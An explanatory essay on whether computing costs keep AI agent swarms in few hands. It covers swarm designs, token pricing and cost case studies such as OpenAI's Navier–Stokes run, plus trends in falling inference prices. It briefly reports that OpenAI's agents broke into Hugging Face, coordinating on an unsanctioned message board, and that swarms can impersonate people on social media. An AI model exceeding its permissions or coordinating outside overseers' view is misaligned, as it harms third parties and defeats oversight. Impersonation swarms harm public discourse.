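# Whether the cost of computing keeps AI agent swarms from becoming a diffuse societal problem

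## What an agent swarm is, what it costs to run and what makes a problem diffuse

An agent swarm is a group of AI agents that work at the same time and share a goal or their findings. Developers have used swarms to write software, prove theorems and research questions too broad for one agent. Each agent uses computing for as long as it works, so larger swarms and longer runs cost more. That cost may limit swarms to a few well-funded companies, or it may fall until almost anyone can run one. The kind of problem swarms could become for everyone else depends partly on which of these happens.

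### Agents, tokens and inference

An agent runs a language model, a program that reads text and writes more of it, in a loop. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes how the model reasons about its goal, calls a tool (such as a web search or a command on a computer), waits for the result, adds it to the text it already has, and repeats the process, for tens to thousands of steps. The accumulated text is the agent's context, which serves as its working memory. The software developer Willison (2026) puts the limit on context at about a million tokens for most models.

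AI models read and write text in tokens, each about three quarters of a word, and companies price the use of their models by the token. Running a trained model is called inference. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, explains in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) that inference has two stages: the model reads all the text in front of it in parallel, then writes its answer one token at a time. Writing uses the chips less efficiently, which is one reason a written token costs more than a token read. A developer guide from Noqta lists Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 costs $1 and $5.

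A compute budget is the computing capacity, or the money for it, that an operator sets aside for a run. A hobbyist's might be twenty dollars. Large companies count theirs in chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, enough for between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

Agent counts refer to running copies of models, not different models. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) treat an agent as one continuously running session of a model. A hundred agents can therefore be one model started a hundred times, and adding another requires no new training.

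### Three ways to arrange a swarm

Strictly speaking, a swarm has no central planner, but OpenHands' *What Is an Agentic Swarm?* notes that software engineers also use the word for a lead agent that hands out work to others. *Agent swarms*, a trial by Defra, the British environment department, fits only the looser sense because its specialist agents work under a central orchestrator. The looser sense is more useful for discussing cost, since both kinds of swarm involve paying for many agents on a single bill.

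The arrangements differ in who reads whose work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines them this way, by who can send messages to whom.

Agents can run in parallel without communicating. Each attempts the whole task or takes a separate piece of it, and a final step collects the answers. According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), xAI's Grok 4 Heavy works roughly this way, with several copies of the model trying the same problem. Running a hundred such agents costs about a hundred times as much as running one, plus a little for collecting the answers.

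In another arrangement, a planner splits the task among workers, who report to the planner and not to each other. Claude Research, Anthropic's tool for answering research questions, uses a lead agent as the planner. Anthropic found that it did especially well on questions that break into several independent lines of enquiry. According to Epoch AI, Claude Research uses 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent and 15 times as many as an ordinary chat.

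Agents can also share messages or files directly, without anyone in charge. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes 16 agents that worked from a shared store of code, with no planner, to write a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a machine can run). An agent claimed a task by putting a small text file in a common folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the software forced one to pick another. When Anthropic produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, agents worked in parallel for eleven days, writing statements, checking one another's statements and proving them. Agents can also start sharing without anyone having planned it. OpenAI's agents coordinated their break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for AI models, on an unsanctioned message board, which METR examined in *Brief independent investigation of agents’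 behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Many real systems mix these. Kim and colleagues tested the pure forms and a hybrid in which a planner's workers can also talk among themselves, and measured the overhead of each against one agent working alone. Independent agents added 58%, a planner with workers 285%, agents all messaging one another 263%, and the hybrid 515%. A planner had no less overhead than open discussion in these tests, but it should have less as the group grows because of how much the agents have to read.

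### The price of a run

Counting only what the agents write, the cost of a run is one multiplication:

cost = agents × hours × tokens per agent-hour × price per token

An agent-hour is one agent running for one hour. Suppose 100 agents run for 10 hours, or 1,000 agent-hours, and each writes 150,000 tokens an hour. Together they write 150 million tokens, which cost $75 at $0.50 per million tokens, $1,500 at $10, and $7,500 at $50, the price of Fable 5's output.

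The figure of 150,000 tokens per agent-hour is on the high side. It equals about 42 tokens a second without a pause, a little above the minimum of 35 that Epoch AI assumes users expect. Agents also have to pause while they wait for searches and tests to finish. Carlini's 16 agents wrote 140 million tokens in two weeks, or about 26,000 per agent-hour if they ran around the clock.

The same arithmetic shows how large a swarm a fixed budget can buy. In the invented example, each agent writes 1.5 million tokens over the ten hours. Someone with $1,000 to spend on those tokens could run 13 agents at the highest of the three prices, 66 at the middle one and more than 1,300 at the lowest.

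These figures don't account for whether the work succeeds. Ali and colleagues add the cost of tokens read and of any paid tools, then divide the total by the success rate. If the invented swarm reaches its goal in one run out of four, a success at the top price costs $30,000 in writing alone, not $7,500. A model with cheaper tokens can therefore cost more per success than an expensive one if it fails often.

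### Why reading can cost more than writing

An agent rereads its whole context at every step. If it starts with an empty context and adds 500 tokens per step, then after 100 steps it has written 50,000 tokens and read about 2.5 million. After 200 steps it has written twice as much but read nearly 10 million, four times as much. *Where Should Agents Live?* (Fortuna, Hanžel and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that an agent taking K steps of s tokens each writes sK tokens and reads about sK²/2. The effect is mild over short runs. In the paper's measurements on a small model, carrying the history through six rounds used a third more energy than starting fresh each round.

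Caching lowers the cost of rereading by storing the model's work on earlier text, so each step has to process only what is new. Fortuna and colleagues note that this can keep the cost in proportion to the number of steps when one machine handles them all, but an operator who spreads the steps over several servers may have to pay for the full rereading. The potential savings are large because agents mostly reread what they have already seen, as Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Downing also reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens, compared with 1.4 trillion for humans.

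Epoch AI modeled agents' requests using either 25,000 or 128,000 tokens read for every 1,000 written. The table uses the lower ratio for the invented swarm, without caching. Each token read is priced at a fifth of each token written, as it is for Fable 5.

| Price per million tokens written | Writing only | Writing and uncached reading |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $75 | $450 |
| $10 | $1,500 | $9,000 |
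| $50 | $7,500 | $45,000 |

The agents that wrote Carlini's compiler read 2 billion tokens, about 14 for each one they wrote, and the whole project cost just under $20,000. That is about $140 per million tokens written, so a budget based only on the price of written tokens would have fallen well short.

Agents also read each other's messages. If each of n agents sends one message to all the others, there are n(n−1) readings. Ten agents do 90 readings and a hundred do 9,900, so ten times as many agents do 110 times as much reading. Caching helps less here, because each message is new text to the agents that receive it. At 500 tokens a message and $10 per million tokens read, one round among a hundred agents costs about $50. Among 10,000 agents, the size of OpenAI's largest known run, it would cost about $500,000.

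Fortuna and colleagues measured the effect in energy, a fair stand-in for computing. They had teams of 2 to 30 agents read everything their teammates wrote. With the model serving many requests at once, as a commercial provider would, energy per query rose from 130 joules for two agents to 4,400 for thirty. Fifteen times as many agents therefore used 34 times the energy. This is more than proportional, but far less than the 225 times that a pure square law would give, because writing used part of the energy.

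An operator can avoid most of this growth. Independent agents don't read each other's output at all. With a planner and 100 workers, a round takes 200 readings, because each worker reads one instruction and the planner reads 100 reports. The planner's context then becomes the limit, because 100 reports of 10,000 tokens each would fill a million-token context. A shared folder or message board lets each agent look up only what it needs. The n(n−1) figure therefore applies only to swarms in which every agent reads every other agent's output.

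### Two senses of "diffuse"

People who call a problem diffuse may mean that its harm is spread out, or that its causes are. A problem is diffuse in effect when it harms many people or institutions, each perhaps only a little. When a single factory spills chemicals into a river, the spill may reach many towns downstream, but it has one owner, and a regulator who closes that factory's outlet ends it. A problem is diffuse in source when so many operators cause it that no small group of them could end it. Exhaust from millions of cars is like this. No carmaker's chairman or fleet owner can clear the air by deciding to stop, so governments have to fall back on rules that reach every car. (Exhaust is diffuse in effect as well, but the spill shows that one can occur without the other.)

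The cost of computing affects the number of sources because an operator drops out when a run costs more than they can raise or more than they expect to gain from it. If a harmful run costs $75, many people could pay for it on a whim. At $7,500, most of them could not, or would not bother. At several million dollars, there are few enough possible operators for a government to identify each one.

Cost affects how widely the harm spreads only indirectly. A higher price means fewer runs, and smaller ones for the same money, so the total damage may well fall. But the number of people a single run harms depends on its target. A swarm that breaks into software used by half the world's hospitals affects all of those hospitals, whether the operator paid $75 or $7.5 million. A high price can therefore prevent harm that comes from many separate operators and still leave the harm that one operator does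 to many people.

Three views of the cost barrier follow from different estimates of what a harmful swarm needs. The first is that large swarms can do things small ones cannot, but cost so much to run that only a few well-funded operators will have them, so the trouble they cause will come from those few. The second is that the barrier is temporary, because the price of a given level of AI performance is falling. It is falling faster than for any earlier transformative technology, according to research summarised by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The third is that a swarm can do widespread harm with so little computing that cost was never much of a barrier.

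## The view that computing costs keep large swarms in few hands

The argument that large swarms will stay with a few well-funded operators goes like this:

1. Notable results from swarms take very many agent-hours.
2. An operator can get that many agent-hours only by setting aside a compute budget for the run.
3. Few operators have a budget of that size.
4. So the trouble that swarms cause comes from a few operators, and a government can deal with it by watching them.

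This argument is a reconstruction. Several people have written about individual steps in it, mostly while discussing other topics, but none of them argues for the whole.

Jonas Kunst, a professor of communication at BI Norwegian Business School, co-wrote a commentary in the journal *Science* about swarms that pose as ordinary people on social media. According to Live Science's *Next-generation AI 'swarms' will invade social media by mimicking human behavior*, Kunst said that such a swarm could have hundreds or even a million agents, that the number scales with computing power, and that social media companies' own restrictions might also limit it. This fits the idea that large swarms require large budgets, but Kunst was warning about swarms in general and did not say that only a few operators would have them.

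OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* makes a similar point about companies. It calls computing the scarcest resource in AI and describes a market where "access to compute defines who can scale". It discusses OpenAI's own growth, though, not who might run a swarm.

The closest scholarly argument is about training models, which costs far more than running them. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown describe two effects of cheaper and more efficient computing. The access effect is that more people can train a model of a given standard. The performance effect is that everyone, including the biggest spenders, can train a better model for the same money. If the same holds for running swarms, which goes beyond their paper, swarms as large as today's largest could become common while the largest swarms of the day stayed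 in few hands.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run

The best evidence for the argument is a run from September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For some 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for an answer since 2000. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that a smooth flow can break down in this way when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

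On 1 September, OpenAI set agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others, after hearing a rumour that someone else had solved two problems of this rank. It used an internal model that it describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, the best model it sold at the time. It divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another, and asked some groups for a proof and others for a disproof.

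One of the smaller groups then solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. It moved agents from the other Millennium problems, showed them the Euler solution, and used its coding agent Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. A group of about 10,000 agents working at once found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

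The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. Across all the problems OpenAI tried, they sent 4.9 million messages and wrote about 300 billion tokens.

OpenAI has not published the exact cost of solving the problem. Its executives told reporters that it cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated several million in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

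The token counts allow a rough check. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, a blog post named after OpenAI's own, worked out that 300 billion written tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI sells Astra at $50 per million tokens written, so the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes alone come to less than half of that:

130,000 million tokens × $50 per million = $6.5 million

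$6.5 million ÷ (10,000 agents × 88 hours) ≈ $7 per agent-hour

Both results are rough. The 10,000 agents did not all start at once, and if the group averaged half its final size over the 88 hours, the hourly cost per agent doubles to about $15. But agents in other groups may have written some of the 130 billion tokens, which would lower that cost.

The price per token is uncertain too. LiteLLM, a tool for sending requests to many companies' models, lists Astra at half price for work that can wait and at $75 per million written tokens for requests with very long contexts. At those prices, the same writing would cost $3.25 million or $9.75 million. OpenAI itself pays for chips and electricity rather than the list price, and Willison points out that nobody outside the company knows what the internal model costs to run.

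These figures exclude the tokens the agents read. If they read 14 tokens for each one they wrote, as the agents that built Carlini's compiler did, they read about 1.8 trillion. That would add $1.8 million at Astra's price for cached text, or $18 million at its full price for reading.

Press reports disagree about the total. The headline of Latent Space's *OpenAI reports Navier-Stokes singularity find in 88 hours using Astra-next* (2026) puts it above $40 million, without showing how. A bill of about that size is possible at list prices if the agents read 25 tokens for every one they wrote and OpenAI cached none of it, but this seems an odd way to run 10,000 agents. Bubeck's "several million" is the better figure, since it comes from the company that paid and fits the price of the written tokens. Willison's $15 million doesn't conflict with it, because it covers every problem OpenAI tried.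 (The press also disagrees about the date. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) has the agents starting on 28 August, which is when OpenAI began to train the model. They finished on 5 September, so 88 hours earlier was 1 or 2 September.)

Messages made up only a small part of what the agents wrote. Each of the 10,000 agents sent about 270 messages over the whole run, or one for about every 48,000 tokens it wrote. If every agent had read every message, at 500 tokens a message, the reading alone would have cost $135 million at Astra's list price. So the agents probably read only a small part of what the others sent, and most of the money probably went to each agent's own work on the problem.

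### Peter Steinberger's bill

A second case comes from software development. Peter Steinberger created OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs AI agents on a user's own computer, and now works at OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes how Steinberger's team of three ran about 100 coding agents on the project for 30 days. The agents reviewed proposed changes to the code, looked for security holes, sorted out duplicate bug reports and wrote fixes. They used 603 billion tokens over 7.6 million requests, mostly with the model GPT-5.5, and OpenAI paid the bill of $1,305,088.81.

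Steinberger used a fast mode that costs more per token, and said the bill would have been about $300,000, or 77% less, without it.

The whole bill for Steinberger's 603 billion tokens works out at $2.16 per million, against $50 per million for Navier–Stokes, mainly because the two counts cover different things. OpenAI counted only the tokens its agents wrote, while Steinberger's total includes everything the agents read. His average request used about 79,000 tokens, far more than an agent would normally write in one step, so nearly all of them must have been context the agent was rereading.

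The cost per million tokens depends heavily on which tokens are counted. For Astra, OpenAI charges $1 per million tokens of cached text. If an agent rereads 79,000 cached tokens and writes 1,000 new ones, the reading costs 7.9 cents and the writing 5 cents, for a total of 12.9 cents. That comes to $129 per million tokens written, or $1.61 per million tokens read and written. The first figure is 80 times the second, though the work and the bill are the same. GPT-5.5 was also cheaper than Astra, though the fast mode must have cancelled some of that saving.

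Agent-hours make a fairer comparison. The table assumes that Steinberger's and Carlini's agents ran around the clock.

| Run | Agent-hours | Cost | Cost per agent-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, written tokens at Astra's price | 880,000 | $6.5 million | $7 |
| Steinberger's agents, fast mode | 72,000 | $1.3 million | $18 |
| Steinberger's agents, normal speed | 72,000 | $300,000 | $4 |
| Carlini's compiler | 5,400 | $20,000 | $4 |

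The figure in the Navier–Stokes row would be higher if it included reading, as the other three do. Even so, an hour of a capable agent's work seems to cost between a few dollars and about twenty. The philosopher Toby Ord has asked whether that hourly cost is rising for the most capable agents. The Navier–Stokes run differs from the others in the number of hours of agent work.

### Whether these cases are typical

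People heard about both runs because they were extreme. OpenAI announced that it had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Steinberger posted a screenshot of an unusually large bill, which PC Gamer's *The creator of OpenClaw used $1,300,000+ of OpenAI tokens in 30 days* calls "a hell of a perk". Someone who runs 20 agents over a weekend for about $4,000 has little reason to announce it, so the published cases make swarms look more expensive than they usually are.

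The same company also paid for both, and had little reason to economise on either. It treated Steinberger's bill as research into how people would write software if tokens cost them nothing. It rushed the Navier–Stokes work because it believed that others had already found a solution. Willison wonders whether a rumour of an unpublished solution could now lead rivals to spend millions of dollars. A mathematician with no rival could spread the work over a month and send the requests at half price.

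The two bills show what OpenAI was willing to spend, which may be well above what the work needed. There could also be larger unreported runs, since a company that spends $20 million on a swarm and gets nothing has no reason to publish that.

### Whether notable results need so many agent-hours

The Euler result came out of the same effort, but it is awkward for the argument. Nearly 100 agents worked on the problem for about 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours. That is less than a hundredth of the Navier–Stokes run, and at the same hourly rate it would have cost about $37,000. Mathematicians had long studied the question, and OpenAI had included it as one of several "easier" problems. OpenAI's researchers were surprised when the agents solved it.

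Still, it took more than $37,000. OpenAI didn't know which problem its agents could solve, so it tried many. The agents wrote about 170 billion tokens on problems other than Navier–Stokes, which would cost $8.5 million at Astra's price, and the Euler group can have written only a small part of them. An operator with only $37,000 would have had to pick the right problem on the first try, and would also have needed the model, which OpenAI had not released.

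Expert knowledge can replace some of this searching. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked for most of a year on closely related problems with the help of Claude and Codex. By 22 August they had a computer-checked proof of their own about the Euler equations, for the case in which an outside force acts on the fluid. According to Quanta Magazine, both they and OpenAI relied heavily on a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed without AI. Buckmaster and Alpöge's proof shows that two people with expert knowledge can produce a notable result, but they have not published what their computing cost, so it may not have been inexpensive.

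Software projects provide similar evidence. Carlini's compiler took 16 agents and $20,000 to build, and the coding company Cursor has priced swarms in which cheaper models do most of the work, according to dsebastien in *Cursor Agent Swarms*.

The premise is probably true of the Navier–Stokes result, reached in 88 hours with the model OpenAI had, although nobody has tried the problem with 1,000 agents. It is not true of notable results in general, and a better model or a better-informed operator reduces the number of agent-hours needed.

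### How many operators could pay

A small swarm doesn't need its own budget, because its agents can run on an ordinary subscription. OpenAI has let OpenClaw's 3.2 million users run agents through a $23-a-month subscription. At $4 per agent-hour, that pays for about six hours, and OpenAI covers the cost of any use beyond that. Anthropic decided it could not sustain this and blocked its subscribers from using OpenClaw and similar programs. If each OpenClaw user ran one agent for an hour, the total would be 3.2 million agent-hours, more than three times the Navier–Stokes run. Those agents would not be a swarm unless they shared a goal or their findings, but many people making small purchases can together buy a large amount of agent time.

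A single operator who wants to run thousands of agents for days needs a dedicated budget. Even at normal speed, each of Steinberger's agents cost about $3,000 a month, which a $23 plan would not cover for long.

The number of operators with such a budget depends on what they want to run. Only OpenAI could have repeated its run exactly, because only OpenAI had the model. A few other laboratories may have had equally good internal models and enough chips to run 10,000 copies. If "few" means the operators capable of a comparable run, there are perhaps five.

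Running 10,000 agents on Astra is different, because Astra is on sale. Latent Space reported that Cognition, which makes a coding agent and is not one of the largest laboratories, had announced raising more than $2 billion, enough for about 300 runs at $6.5 million each. A budget of $1 million would buy about 1,500 agents for 88 hours. There does not seem to be a published count of firms that could spend $1 million on something they badly wanted, but there must be many thousands, since a small company pays its staff roughly that much in a year.

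The cost of running a large swarm is separate from the cost of training the model it uses. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of training a new version of a frontier model in the billions of dollars, and says that universities essentially cannot access the best systems. That is good evidence that few organisations can train such models. Renting one for a large run costs about a thousand times less, so far more organisations can afford it.

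Kilo, a company that sells coding agents, expects everyone to run swarms and predicts serious incidents outside the leading laboratories. It also predicts that companies will spend heavily on security in response, and it has products to sell them. But it has tested swarms on Astra and reports that they did better on hard problems at a lower total cost, because the agents stopped repeating one another's work and quit once one of them had the answer. If others find the same, ordinary firms will have a reason to run swarms and be able to afford them.

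A company that sells a model could keep large swarms rare by limiting how much each customer can use, even after many firms could afford to run them. When the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek tested a new model in September, it allowed each account 20 requests at a time, according to a post that Latent Space summarised. A customer who wanted 10,000 agents working without a break would have needed 500 accounts, though limits on a test version are likely to be tighter than usual.

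### Whether watching a few operators would be enough

If five laboratories ran all the large swarms, a government could place inspectors in each of them, and some governments have already passed laws aimed at large developers. It could not do this with thousands of operators. But most of those operators would rent their agents from a few sellers, and a seller can see when a customer starts 1,500 agents at once. The argument can still hold with many operators if governments watch the sellers. It fails for anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own chips, because no seller can see those agents.

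Even a few well-known operators can cause harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, which had the money and strong reasons to keep them under control. Monitoring would have helped in that case only if someone had foreseen the break-in and been able to stop it.

Konwinski objects that concentration is itself a danger. The best models, the largest groups of chips and many of the most talented researchers are gathering in a small number of closed companies, which Konwinski attributes to the incentives of a few organisations and individuals rather than to anyone's design. The Navier–Stokes run is a mild example. Buckmaster had used OpenAI's tools for the work, then learned that OpenAI had used a far larger swarm on a closely related problem. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the unpublished work, and that it accessed no specific user data to solve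 the problem. It cannot rule out that anonymised data from the two mathematicians' use of its products helped improve its models. Axios asks what happens to scientists when the company that sells them research tools can also mobilise vastly more resources to compete with them. That imbalance would remain even if an inspector found that OpenAI had broken no rule.

The premises are also about notable results, such as a proof that mathematicians had sought for decades, but the conclusion is about causing trouble, which may be much easier. Daniel Schroeder, the lead author of the commentary that Kunst co-wrote, told Live Science that the more sophisticated these bots are, "the less you actually need". The researchers' example is a local community group, where a sudden rush of new members would look suspicious, so an operator would send only a few agents. Three agents working for ten hours at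 $7 an hour would cost $210.

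## The view that falling costs will put large swarms within wide reach

The estimate of $6.5 million for the Navier–Stokes run uses prices from September 2026. AI prices fall quickly, and the argument that the cost barrier is temporary starts from there:

1. The cheapest way to do any fixed task with AI costs several times less every year.
2. So a run that costs millions of dollars now will cost thousands within a few years.
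3. Far more people can spend thousands than can spend millions.
4. So swarms like today's largest will have too many possible operators for anyone to watch.

The argument is about the fixed-capability cost, the lowest price at which any available model reaches a given level of performance. The price of the best model can rise even while this cost falls.

Epoch AI makes nearly all of this argument. According to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, if trends hold, any capability that exists today "will soon be available for very cheap". The best open-weight models that ran on a home graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. Epoch AI concludes that new capabilities will probably be widely available, without restrictions, in under a year, which complicates regulation. But a home graphics card can't run close to 10,000 agents at once, so anyone who wants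 a swarm that large still has to rent chips and needs the price to fall.

### Why the same work gets cheaper

Newer chips do more calculations per dollar. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) puts the saving at 30% a year, using a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI. Better chips alone would do little to make large swarms widely affordable, since a $6.5 million run would still cost $2.2 million after three years.

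Smaller models also catch up with larger ones, partly through distillation, in which a developer records a large model's reasoning on many problems and trains a small model to imitate it. The small model needs less computing for each token. Some large models also save computing by using only part of the model for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and uses 37 billion of them for each token, which Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, counts as an eighteenfold saving in computing.

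Companies have found ways to get more tokens out of the same chips. In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts the next several tokens and the main model checks them all at once, so it can produce several tokens in a single pass when the predictions are right. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how the model GPT-5.6 Sol ran hundreds of experiments on its own draft model, which made token generation over 15% more efficient. Sol also rewrote kernels, the low-level code that runs on the chips, which helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20%. If the two gains don't overlap, the same chips do about 1.4 times as much work. OpenAI expects such improvements to come faster as its models take on more of the engineering.

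A model can also reach the same answer in fewer tokens. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to take a more direct path through a task. OpenAI's agent software also saves computation by cutting off a tool's output at 10,000 tokens unless the model specifies a different limit, and by adding new text only at the end of the context so that cached work on earlier text stays usable. These savings matter especially for agents because they reread so much text.

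Some of the fall in prices comes from sellers accepting lower profits. When OpenAI cut GPT-5.6's prices in July 2026, three weeks after launch, Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) pointed to pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. Du gives an older example from early 2025, when DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million tokens read for R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1. Du takes the gap as evidence that o1's price reflected market power, not cost. But a seller can give up its profit margin only once, so this cause should run out sooner than the others.

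### How fast the price falls

In an early estimate from 2025, Epoch AI tracked the price per token of the cheapest models that could match well-known models' scores on six benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). The price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score. For example, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and got 33% on a set of PhD-level science questions. By December 2024, the small model Phi 4 got 53% and cost $0.12. Epoch AI estimated that the price of matching GPT-4's score on these questions fell by a factor of 40 a year.

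In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain gives reasons to doubt that estimate. The estimate leaves out models that reason at length, which may cost less per token but generate far more tokens. It is also unusually vulnerable to distortion when developers tune their models to the tests or when the training data happens to contain the questions. Epoch AI had already noted that the fastest falls came in the last year of its data and might not continue.

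*Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months*, a post on the forum LessWrong with data up to August 2025, uses the cost per task instead. On WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual programming tasks, the cost of reaching a given score halved about every two months. That rate would cut the cost by a factor of 64 a year, but the cost fell more slowly in the post's own example. Matching GPT-4's score cost about $0.60 a task in June 2023 and $0.0014 some two years later, which is a drop by a factor of about 20 a year. The author warns that the scores all depend on the same models, and that the order in which companies release them can distort the result.

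The most careful estimate comes from Gundlach, Lynch and two colleagues at MIT, who released it in November 2025 and revised it the following March. They collected old price lists for April 2024 to November 2025 from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and compares their prices, and took the lowest price on offer for each model. Epoch AI had recorded how many tokens the models used on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (PhD-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME (a school mathematics competition) and SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software for the model to fix). The researchers multiplied the tokens by their price to get the cost of the whole test, so a model with cheap tokens counts as expensive if it needs a great many of them.

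They then dropped every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, since a buyer would have little reason to choose it. To the rest they fitted this equation:

log(cost of the test) = a + b × score + c × time in years

c gives the yearly change in cost for models with the same score. A c of −1.6, for example, means the cost falls about fivefold each year, because e^1.6 is about 5. The score enters the equation as ln(Y/(1−Y)), where Y is the share of correct answers. A rise from 98% to 99% therefore counts for more than a rise from 50% to 51%, which is usually much easier to achieve.

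| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost | 90% confidence interval | Open-weight models only | Open-weight models, without the gain from chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6 times | 3.2 times |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7 times | 3.3 times |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 | too little data | too little data |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise these results as a fall in cost by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The evidence is weakest for SWE-bench, the benchmark closest to the work agents do. That estimate rests on 13 data points, and its interval includes figures below 1, which would mean that the cost rose.

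They used the open-weight models to separate technical progress from competition, because anyone can host such a model and hosts therefore have little room to charge more than the computing costs them. Dividing the open-weight trend by the gain from chips leaves a factor of a little over 3, which they credit to algorithms, broadly defined to include distillation and better training data. Competition accounts for the difference between the first and third columns of figures. It multiplied the yearly fall by about 1.2 on the science questions and 2.5 on the mathematics.

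(The split between chips and algorithms is slightly uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year, but the title of the estimate they cite has performance per dollar *rising* by 30%, which is a fall in cost of only 23%. With that figure, the part for algorithms would be about 3.5.)

How fast costs fall also depends on the level of performance. Costs fell by a factor of 31 a year for models with the highest scores on GPQA-Diamond, but only 1.7 for those with the lowest. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that distillation and designs like DeepSeek-V3's may have reduced costs more for the stronger models. Another possible reason is that the first model to reach a new level is rarely efficient, so the next developer can easily make savings.

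Denain gives one example from the middle of this range. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million at its low effort setting. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Denain was replying to Toby Ord, who argues that recent progress in AI brings a lasting cost for every use. Denain grants that a new ability can be expensive at first. But if a job cost $50,000 with the first AI able to do it, a tenfold fall each year, the fastest rate in Denain's range of 5 to 10 times, would bring that to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

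### What happened to prices in 2026

OpenAI cut its prices several times in the second half of 2026. Its GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models came in several sizes, with Luna the smallest and Sol larger. Astra, which arrived in September, was larger still. The table gives the price per million output tokens.

| Size | Early July | After the summer cuts | Late September | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | $6.00 | $1.20 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
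| Sol | $30 | $20 | $10 | $10 |
| Astra | not yet on sale | not yet on sale | $50 | $40 |

The summer price cut to Luna is the largest in the table. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) credits it to improvements in the models, the systems that serve them and the agent software. But the gains OpenAI quantified come to 1.4 times, while Luna's price fell fivefold. Other engineering gains may explain some of the difference, since OpenAI also mentions savings from load balancing (spreading requests evenly over its chips) without giving a figure. So may the competition that Axios described.

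OpenAI also compared Luna with the best models of a year earlier and found that it performed similarly at about 6% of the cost per task. That is a roughly 17-fold drop in a year, faster than MIT's range. But OpenAI chose the comparison, and published it in an announcement meant to sell the model.

The summer price of GPT-5.6 Sol was a promotion, which AWS promised only until 21 November in *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). Before the promotion ended, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol at half the promotional price. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reported that GPT-6 Sol did better on benchmarks than GPT-5.6 Sol.

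The next version, GPT-6.1 Sol, followed on 29 September at the same price. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* says it nearly matches GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month, at a fifth of the price per token. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) supports this with independent tests. The new Sol scored one point below Astra on a broad index of benchmarks and cost $0.72 per task, against $3.26 for Astra. On an index of coding agents, one setting of Sol scored a point higher than Astra for less than 15% of the cost. So within a month, the cost of roughly the same performance had fallen by more than three quarters.

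The price of OpenAI's best model rose from $20 per million output tokens in late August to $50 when Astra came out. The average price customers pay can therefore rise even while each model gets cheaper, if enough customers switch to better, more expensive models. List prices alone don't show whether that happened in 2026.

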